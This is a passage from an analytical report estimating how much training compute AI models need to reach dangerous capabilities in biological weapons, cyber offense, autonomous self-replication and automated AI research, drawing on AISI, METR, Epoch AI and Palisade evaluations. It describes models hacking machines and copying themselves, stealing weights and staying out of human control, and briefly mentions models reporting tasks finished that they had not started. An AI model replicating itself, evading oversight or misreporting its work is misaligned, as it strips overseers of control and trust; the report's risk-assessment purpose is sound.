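Anthropic has judged that none of its models reaches CB-2, its level for novel weapons. But in June 2026 it described its decision on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

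Mythos 5.1 brought only modest gains. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert who has tested Anthropic's models has yet rated one as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic lists the model's shortcomings as weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. However, one of Anthropic's exercises suggests greater capability. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, planned a defense against a crop disease. The two teams with specialists scored slightly higher than the three with generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. This is close to what CB-2 describes, a model substituting for scarce expertise, but five teams are too few to be conclusive.

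Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance beforehand. The complaint is fair, because without a stated pass mark outsiders can't tell how close a failing model came to passing, so its failure only loosely fixes the lower end of the bracket.

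### Cyber: a jump in April 2026

Cyber tests are easier to repeat and score, and AISI has run a long and fairly consistent series of them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a particular skill. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten or more years in the field. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

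Models went from failing this range to completing it within a few months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 soon finished it in 3 of 10 attempts as well. For the expert-level narrow tasks, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4.

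Scores on another long test rose similarly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the company's multi-step benchmark at the end of 2025. By June 2026, Mythos 5 was completing 36.7% of its runs.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed. With only ten attempts, the increase from 3 to 6 could be chance, but AISI treats the change as real. If it is, two versions of one model can differ noticeably in capability even though outsiders would assign them the same compute figure.

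Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index and measures how far the new models departed from the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. If normal progress combines a fivefold yearly growth in training compute with a tenfold yearly gain from better methods, 7 months of progress is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute, and the interval runs from about 3-fold to 70-fold. The jump could therefore reflect a much larger training run, though nobody outside Anthropic can check this without a compute figure from the company. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view in *Claude Mythos #3*, arguing that Mythos fits the earlier trend once its greater size and the time elapsed are taken into account.

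The index mostly measures exploit development, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI finds the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level, but the program that gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview included up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

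An attacker needs to both find flaws and develop exploits, so the crossing point depends on whichever ability takes more compute. If earlier models could already find flaws well, as Epoch AI believes, exploit development was probably what held attackers back. In that case, the jump in April is strong evidence about the crossing point, even though Mythos Preview may have added little to the search for flaws.

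Open-weight models have followed quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models from 4 months earlier. On the ranges it was closer to Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If better methods reduce the compute needed tenfold each year, a developer 4 to 7 months behind could match the frontier model with a quarter to half of its compute. This would lower the upper end of the bracket, unless the later developer succeeded by learning from a stronger model's outputs.

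The gap also depends on how much success the tester requires. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier in July 2026. On the 32-step range, it reached step 17 on average, according to Forkast, while leading US models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so it had already reached the level if one success is enough.

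None of these results shows that a model can break into well-defended systems. The 32-step range has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described three newer, harder ranges with stronger security, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, matched Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the same month that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra did. GPT-6 is therefore the best candidate for the upper end of the compute estimate, although a simulated network is still easier to attack safely and repeatedly than a real power grid or bank.

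### The brackets in FLOP

The table below gives brackets based on this evidence. Each bracket is a rough 80% interval set by judgment, with about a 10% chance that the crossing point lies below the lower end. For the 2026 models, the lower ends use the extrapolation from Opus 4, divided by 2.2 to allow for error, and the upper ends use the extrapolation from Grok-3. Because the evidence comes from different dates, the last column restates each bracket for the methods of December 2026. This adjustment assumes that the compute needed has fallen tenfold a year for the lower ends and threefold a year for the upper ends, but it leaves the upper ends of the novel-weapon and well-defended-system brackets unchanged.

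| Capability level | Lower end from | Upper end from | Bracket at the time (FLOP) | Bracket with December 2026 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons, if the precaution is right | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Known biological weapons, if the trial is right | Opus 4 | Mythos 5.1 | 7 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Novel biological weapons | Mythos 5.2 | No success yet; a guess | 7 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ |
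| Cyberattacks on weakly defended networks | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 2 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Cyberattacks on well-defended critical systems | Mythos 5 | GPT-6, if its range result counts | 4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ |

The levels chosen earlier for the first crossing are known weapons in biology and well-defended critical systems in cyber offense. The biology figures depend most on the adjustment for better methods, because they start from models more than 18 months old. If efficiency gains are smaller at low compute, as some experiments suggest, the lower ends of the first two rows are too low.

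We can combine the precaution and the trial into one bracket for known weapons by assuming that they are equally likely to be right and that each bracket is the 80% interval of a normal distribution over the logarithm of compute. With December 2026 methods, the combined 80% interval is about 9 × 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP, with a median of about 1.4 × 10²⁵. Compared with using the precaution alone, including the trial raises the upper end by a factor of about 25, but the lower end only from 6 × 10²³ to 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

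## Estimating how much compute autonomous replication and automated AI research require

The training compute needed for autonomous replication and automated AI research is harder to bound than the compute needed for biological weapons or cyber offense. Researchers have watched small open-weight models copy themselves, and anyone can roughly estimate those models' training compute, but the tests demanded far less than the threshold set for autonomous replication. Most of the evidence on automated research comes from inside OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not publish their models' training compute.

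### The parts of replication

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides autonomous replication into four parts:

- **Obtaining weights.** The model gets hold of its own weights (the file of parameters), which may sit in a protected system.
- **Obtaining resources.** It acquires money or computers to run new copies.
- **Replicating onto compute.** It installs itself on a new machine and starts running there.
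- **Persistence.** It keeps its access to that machine and stays out of human control for a long time.

AISI split these parts into 20 groups of tasks, ranging from opening a cloud account to coordinating a network of machines. It ran the tasks in isolated environments and simulated outside services where possible.

Seven frontier models took the tests. On 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest variants, it had those odds in only 9 groups. Models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the identity check, which was modeled on those used by financial firms, and they struggled to get past realistic protection around the weights or to set up copies that would keep running. These results are now out of date, and even at the time, AISI expected scores on the identity check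 to rise soon because better image generators had come out after the tests.

Allowing ten attempts is lenient. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about even odds of at least one success in ten, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. That is a fair measure when failure has no consequences, but if the first failure alerts a defender, the model's real chance is closer to 7%.

AISI draws a firm conclusion only when a model fails. A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can do each of them might still fail to complete the whole chain. Some failures are also ambiguous, because models sometimes reported finishing a task they had not started, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. These failures are weak evidence about ability, so they should not raise the lower end of the bracket.

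### Copying with nobody in the way

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole chain of steps in March 2025, in a setting where nobody tried to stop the models. They gave 32 models, nearly all of them open-weight, a simple program for issuing commands to a computer, then asked each one to copy itself to another machine that it could access. The model had to log in, transfer its files, install any missing software and start a copy that would keep working if the original stopped. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded.

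The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. Pan and colleagues saw no successes among models that scored below about 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark. The correlation between success and a general capability score was 0.694, which squares to 0.48, so general capability accounts for about half of the variation in success. Some models are therefore much better at copying themselves than their general scores suggest, and those models determine the crossing point.

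Multiplying a model's parameter count by its number of training tokens and by six gives an estimate of its training compute in FLOP. If the models were trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 405B was, the 14-billion-parameter model took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the 123-billion-parameter model about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The real token counts could easily differ from this by a factor of two or three. Even so, about 10²⁴ FLOP was apparently enough in early 2025 to train a model that could copy itself if nothing blocked it.

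### Copying by breaking in

In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* described a harder test. The model had to find a flaw in a web application on another computer, use it to get in, and start a working copy of a model there. The copy could then attack the next machine. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the models were told which computers to attack but had to find the flaws on their own.

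The table below compares the success rates with rough figures for training compute. The Opus 4 figure is Epoch AI's speculative estimate, and the Opus 4.6 figure extrapolates from it by assuming that compute grows fivefold a year. The range for Alibaba's Qwen models assumes they were trained on one to three times as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Success rate | Weights it copied | Training compute (FLOP) |
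|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | About 5% | Qwen's | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | Qwen's | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | Qwen's | No estimate |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | Its own | 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% | Its own | 9 × 10²³ to 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 122-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model may have used more training compute. The larger model activates only 10 billion parameters for each token, so it would have taken less than half as much compute to train on the same number of tokens. It also belongs to an earlier generation.

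More surprisingly, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded several times as often as Opus 4 with perhaps a twentieth to a sixtieth of the compute, about a year later. That drop in compute is faster than Ho's best guess of tenfold a year and near MIRI's catch-up rate of sixtyfold. Part of the gain may have come from distillation from stronger models, which the compute figure leaves out, and the token counts are assumed. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate this crossing point from frontier models alone.

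Palisade Research had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 install Qwen's weights because the models can't reach their own weights, which are on company servers. The 81% therefore measures skill at breaking in and setting up a model. To replicate itself, Opus 4.6 would also have to steal its own weights and find machines powerful enough to run them, whereas Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100 chip. The theft matters less for a ceiling, because the capability level should be defined as if anyone could download the model, but the model would still need to find powerful enough machines.

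### Why surviving takes more than copying

Palisade Research's targets had weak defenses. Min notes in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the researchers planted the flaws deliberately, while real networks often have security monitoring and tools that block attacks. Min also describes a run in which Qwen3.6-27B spread through computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. In Palisade Research's simulator, which extrapolates from such results, Opus makes 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak targets, and Palisade Research calls the result an upper limit.

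Simple arithmetic shows how much the targets matter. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it:

new copies per copy = attempts before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds

At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, a copy needs just over three attempts on average to succeed. The model's successful jumps took about 50 minutes each, so if failures take as long, a copy has to survive for about two and a half hours. If only one in a hundred of the machines it tries were as weak as the test machines and had a suitable chip (an invented figure), a copy would need about 300 attempts, which would take ten and a half days. Each attempt could alert someone, and the owner of a hijacked machine may notice that an expensive chip is busy.

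A model could avoid this by renting computers instead of hijacking them, but then it would need a steady income and a way past identity checks. None of the three studies comes close to testing the level set earlier, where copies survive organized efforts to stop them. The studies show that copying is no longer the obstacle, so the point at which models reach that level depends on their ability to earn money, hide and recover from losses.

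The training compute that replication takes also depends on the defenders. Better methods reduce it, but better monitoring by cloud companies raises it, and a defense that works well against one model may work against many. Of the four capabilities, replication probably has the crossing point that people could raise most by means other than a ceiling, with cyber offense close behind.

### How much research models can do

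For automated research, the most widely cited measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

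The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress. If a year of progress is worth a 50-fold increase in compute (fivefold from larger runs and tenfold from better methods), the same error corresponds to a factor of about four in compute.

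A bigger problem is that nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough to replace a research staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead previously used time horizons to forecast when AI would replace software engineers, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to that point. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds engineers up. They estimate how fast U − 1 doubles, where U is the speedup, so going from 1.2 times normal speed to 1.4 times is one doubling.

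Research also includes work that is hard to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Choosing what to evaluate is close to choosing what to investigate, which a model would have to do well to replace a research staff.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, when assigned real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needs one task of each kind and the outcomes are independent, the agents would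 finish both about 20% of the time.

The success rate's doubling in seven months is impressive, but it can't keep doubling. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and presumably picked ones they expected the models to complete. These figures are good evidence that current models can't replace the staff, but weaker evidence of how far short they fall.

### Anthropic's own level

Anthropic's level can be met in either of two ways, and the company is much closer to doubling the rate of progress than to replacing its research staff. According to its public report of August 2026, AI had sped up the company's work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had access to the private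 version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. By early November, Anthropic had made a stronger statement than in August, writing in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

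METR spent 11 weeks on that assessment, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

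Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that progress in public models alone could still look steady apart from a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes visible with the unreleased models, whose training compute is also the hardest to guess.

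If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI's contribution is a speedup of about 1.7 times. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how strictly one reads Anthropic's requirement that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI. To bracket the estimate, it seems fair to treat the models Anthropic was using in October as having reached this level. They have not reached the more demanding threshold of replacing the research staff, which is the one chosen for the first crossing.

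### Why one model's training compute is not enough

A novice trying to make a biological weapon needs only one copy of a model, but automating AI research requires compute for running many copies at once and for testing their ideas. The training compute needed to automate research therefore depends on how much compute is available for both.

Cotra's reasoning about the doubled pace shows how these inputs combine. Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more training compute. In orders of magnitude a year, call the two contributions s and c. If c stays the same and the total doubles, the new contribution from methods, s′, has to make up the difference:

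s′ + c = 2(s + c), so s′/s = 2 + c/s

With the rates above, s is 1 (tenfold) and c is 0.7 (fivefold), so methods have to improve 2.7 times as fast as before. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup.

Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

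If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling research output takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. After also accounting for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that the current boost to labor is roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, although self-reports are a weak check.

By the same formula, a developer with only a quarter of the experiment compute has half the research output unless it gets four times as much labor from its models. A model that could double the pace of progress at Anthropic might make little difference at a company with a hundredth of the chips.

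Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiment compute will hold back automated research, but that the shortage could still matter later. Davidson also raises the possibility that many new methods work only at larger scales, which is consistent with the experiments described earlier, where most efficiency gains appeared only at large scale. If so, a cap on training compute would slow the search for better methods, however good the automated researchers are.

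Running the agents also takes a lot of compute, none of which a limit on training compute would cover. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily bills as high as $23,000. If each dollar buys half an hour on an H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, then $2,400 buys 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. A thousand researchers who each spend this much on 250 days a year would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, nearly as much as it took to train Grok-3. The true figure is probably lower, because list prices include a profit and chips are less efficient when generating text.

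We therefore have to fix the other inputs to express the crossing point as one number. A natural choice is the number of chips that a leading developer had for agents and experiments in late 2026. With fewer chips, the crossing point would be higher, because each copy of the model would have to be more capable. A treaty that limits training runs but lets data centers keep growing would gradually lower the crossing point by making more chips available.

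### From a forecast date to a compute figure

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to METR's assessment by sharply shortening its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers working without AI, which is at least as demanding as replacing an existing staff. Until August, the highest chance any of them gave it of arriving before 2029 was 50%.

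The forecast should have wide error bars, since it can move by a year or more in three months. The change rests largely on METR's estimate, and most of the evidence for that estimate is redacted. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that their modeling may contain errors. But the trends from OpenAI and METR point in the same direction, and the forecast is one of the few sources for an upper end.

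To convert the date into compute, we start from rough figures for frontier models in November 2026, 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP (extrapolating from Opus 4) and 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP (extrapolating from Grok-3). A year of normal progress has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 50, so a model that arrives in late 2027 would be equivalent to one trained with 8 × 10²⁸ to 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP using the methods of December 2026.

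This could be too low, because the forecasters expect faster progress than normal, so the gain over the year could be more than 50-fold. It could also be too high, because the first model to reach a level is usually trained with more compute than it needed. An upper end of 10³⁰ FLOP leaves some room for the forecast to be wrong.

### The brackets in FLOP

The brackets below are rough 80% intervals, adjusted to December 2026 methods in the same way as those for biology and cyber offense. The two endpoints based on guesses and the one based on the forecast need no adjustment.

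| Capability level | Lower end from | Upper end from | Bracket with December 2026 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication onto weakly defended machines | A third of the low figure for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | High figure for Qwen3.6-27B | 8 × 10²² to 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Replication despite organized efforts to stop it | A guess | No success yet; a guess | 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ |
| Doubling the pace of AI progress | Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's models of October 2026 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁷ |
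| Replacing a leading developer's research staff | Mythos 5.2 | Forecasts for 2027 | 7 × 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ |

Opus 4.5 is in the third row because it dates from late 2025, when factors other than AI probably played a larger part in the acceleration, according to METR. The second and fourth rows show the levels chosen earlier for the first crossing.

Replication has the widest bracket at the chosen level, at four orders of magnitude, compared with a little over three for replacing a research staff, about three for known biological weapons and two for attacks on well-defended systems. The evidence for the lower end is especially weak. Opus 4.6, whose compute comes to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with current methods, still failed about one time in five against machines with planted flaws. This suggests that it would not last long against organized defenders, but no one has tested that, so the bracket extends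 down to a quarter of Opus 4.6's compute and could reasonably extend further. AISI named end-to-end tests with realistic security as a next step after *RepliBench*. A series of such tests, on models of different sizes and with active defenders, would narrow the bracket more than another demonstration on undefended machines.

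## Allowing for small and specialized models

Most of the brackets so far come from tests of large general language models. A developer might reach the same capability with something smaller, such as a model trained only on protein sequences, and a general ceiling has to hold against that model as well. So each capability's crossing point is itself a minimum, taken over the routes that lead to it:

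T = min(general route, specialized route)

For some capabilities a specialized route may not exist. Let G(x) be the probability that the general route needs less than x FLOP, S(x) the same probability for the specialized route if it exists, and q the probability that it exists. If the routes are independent, then

P(T < x) = 1 − (1 − G(x)) × (1 − q × S(x))

The invented forecast from earlier has a median of 10²⁷ FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If we add a 20% chance of a specialized route with a median of 10²⁴ FLOP and the same spread, the median of T falls only by about half, to about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the 10% quantile falls by a factor of about fifty, from 5 × 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴ FLOP. The right place to set the ceiling can therefore depend on a specialized route that probably doesn't exist.

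There are three ways to reach a dangerous capability with little training compute, and training compute means something different in each. If a developer trains a model on one domain's data, the right figure is the compute used to train that model. If a small general model learns from a larger one, the figure depends on whether the larger model's compute is included. If experts build software around a small model to divide up the work and check the answers, much of the ability comes from that software, which has no training compute.

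### Learning from a larger model

Distillation can make a crossing point look hundreds of times lower for the small model, called the student, than for the teacher. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and has 200 billion active parameters. The student has 30 billion parameters and first trains on 15.6 trillion ordinary tokens, which takes 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of worked examples. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and training the student on them takes another 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

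| What the total includes | Training compute of the student (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus writing the examples | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |

Writing the examples hardly matters, but including the teacher raises the total by a factor of nearly 300.

Which total is right depends on when the ceiling starts. A ceiling limits each model separately, so what counts is the largest single model that the route requires. If no teacher exists yet, someone has to train one first, and the crossing point is

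max(teacher's compute, student's compute)

or 10²⁷ FLOP here. If the teacher already exists, the route needs only the student, and the crossing point is 3 × 10²⁴.

For capabilities that some model already has, including much of cyber offense, the student's compute is therefore the relevant figure. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and as AISI points out, nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good at simulated attacks as Mythos 5, and anyone can now use it to teach a smaller model. Qwen3.6-27B's success at copying itself may also be partly due to a stronger teacher. No model can yet replace a research staff, so for that capability the teacher's compute still counts.

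A law could require developers to add the teacher's compute to the student's total. This would make many student models illegal, but no harder to train. An inspector who sees only the student's training run would also have to find out where the data came from. To estimate what is physically possible below a compute ceiling, we should count only the student's own training compute whenever a teacher is available.

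The student also has to keep enough of the teacher's ability, and small losses compound over long tasks. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance on its benchmarks. If a perfect teacher's student had a 97% chance of succeeding at each step of a 32-step attack, it would finish the whole attack only about 38% of the time, since 0.97³² ≈ 0.38. Distillation is therefore likely to work better for short tasks than for the long chains of steps that most of the capability levels involve.

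### Models trained on biological sequences

Biology has the clearest candidates for a specialized route. Proteins and DNA can be written as long strings of letters, so developers can train models on them much as they train language models on text. The trained models can predict the effect of a mutation or propose new sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give these figures for some of the largest:

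| Model | Trained on | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA from all domains of life | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 98 billion | 771 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| Evo 1 | DNA, mainly from bacteria and similar organisms | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.26 × 10²² |

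A general ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would permit all four, although a 2023 US order set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The versions that people can download may be much smaller still. ESM3 comes in three sizes, and only the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, has open weights. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the developers' announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, confirms that this figure is for the 98-billion-parameter version. By the six-operations rule, training the small model on one pass over 771 billion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of that.

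Training compute for biological models is growing more slowly than it used to. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which covers six years up to early 2024, estimates that it grew 8- to 10-fold a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, which allows for a change in the growth rate, finds that compute for the leading protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since May 2021 (interval 2.0 to 6.0). Models built for one kind of prediction, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, use about a tenth as much compute, and that amount has grown 2.2-fold a year since May 2022 (interval 1.1 to 7.4).

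At 3.7-fold a year, training compute would grow from Evo 2's level to 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 months. It would take 10 months at the fastest rate in the interval and a little over two years at the slowest. These rates are based on only 18 protein language models and 17 specialized ones, and they change noticeably if the analysis includes more models from each year.

Few developers of these models report any precautions. In 2026, Epoch AI built a database of 1,196 biological models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of them. More than half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models. Of the frontier language models in the database, 95% have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Only 2.5% of the models in the database have a documented risk assessment. Many of the others may need neither safeguards nor an assessment, since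 a typical model in the database does something like suggesting drug molecules. But nobody has reported looking for dangerous abilities in most of these models, so the absence of a known crossing is weak evidence that none has happened.

About a fifth of the models in the database (253 of the 1,196) are modified versions of existing models, and 58 of these start from the ESM-2 family. Modifying a model can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. As with distillation, the right compute figure depends on whether the original is available, as it is for models with open weights.

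### More data or more compute

Training compute predicts the average performance of language models fairly well, but it seems to be a worse guide for biological models. Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. It also notes that their compute is harder to estimate because their designs vary so much.

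Training data can cost far more than compute, as AlphaFold 2 shows. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an article for the research organization GovAI, that training the model cost about $1 million at 2021 cloud prices and might cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. The protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion, roughly 12,000 times the 2021 compute cost.

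Models whose developers deliberately left data out provide more direct evidence. Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) from Evo 2's training. They tested how well the model's predictions matched laboratory measurements of what mutations do to proteins. Evo 2 was competitive with the best comparable models on bacterial and human proteins, but its predictions for proteins from viruses that infect humans had no correlation with the measurements. When they tried to generate such proteins with the model, the results were effectively random.

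ESM3's developers also removed data on viruses from the open version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to the model card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that excluding viral proteins noticeably reduced ESM3's performance on virus-related benchmarks.

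Evo 2 used more compute than any other biological model in the table above and still learned nothing useful about the viruses missing from its data. For this kind of ability, large amounts of compute can't replace the data. The experiments provide less evidence about the opposite case, a developer with the data but little compute, which is the case that determines the crossing point. Bloomfield and colleagues say researchers also need to test which kinds of data matter. They assume that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave are especially important, but some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

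If data are the main limit, a specialized crossing point can fall suddenly. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed by some factor each year, and a ceiling can allow for that in advance. But a newly published dataset could make a capability possible with an amount of compute that was previously too small, even if algorithms stay the same. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose five levels of restriction on biological data, with no limits on the vast majority of it and the strictest controls on new data about the most dangerous changes to viruses. Such controls might do more to raise a specialized crossing point than any ceiling that still allows ordinary biology research.

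### From a design to a weapon

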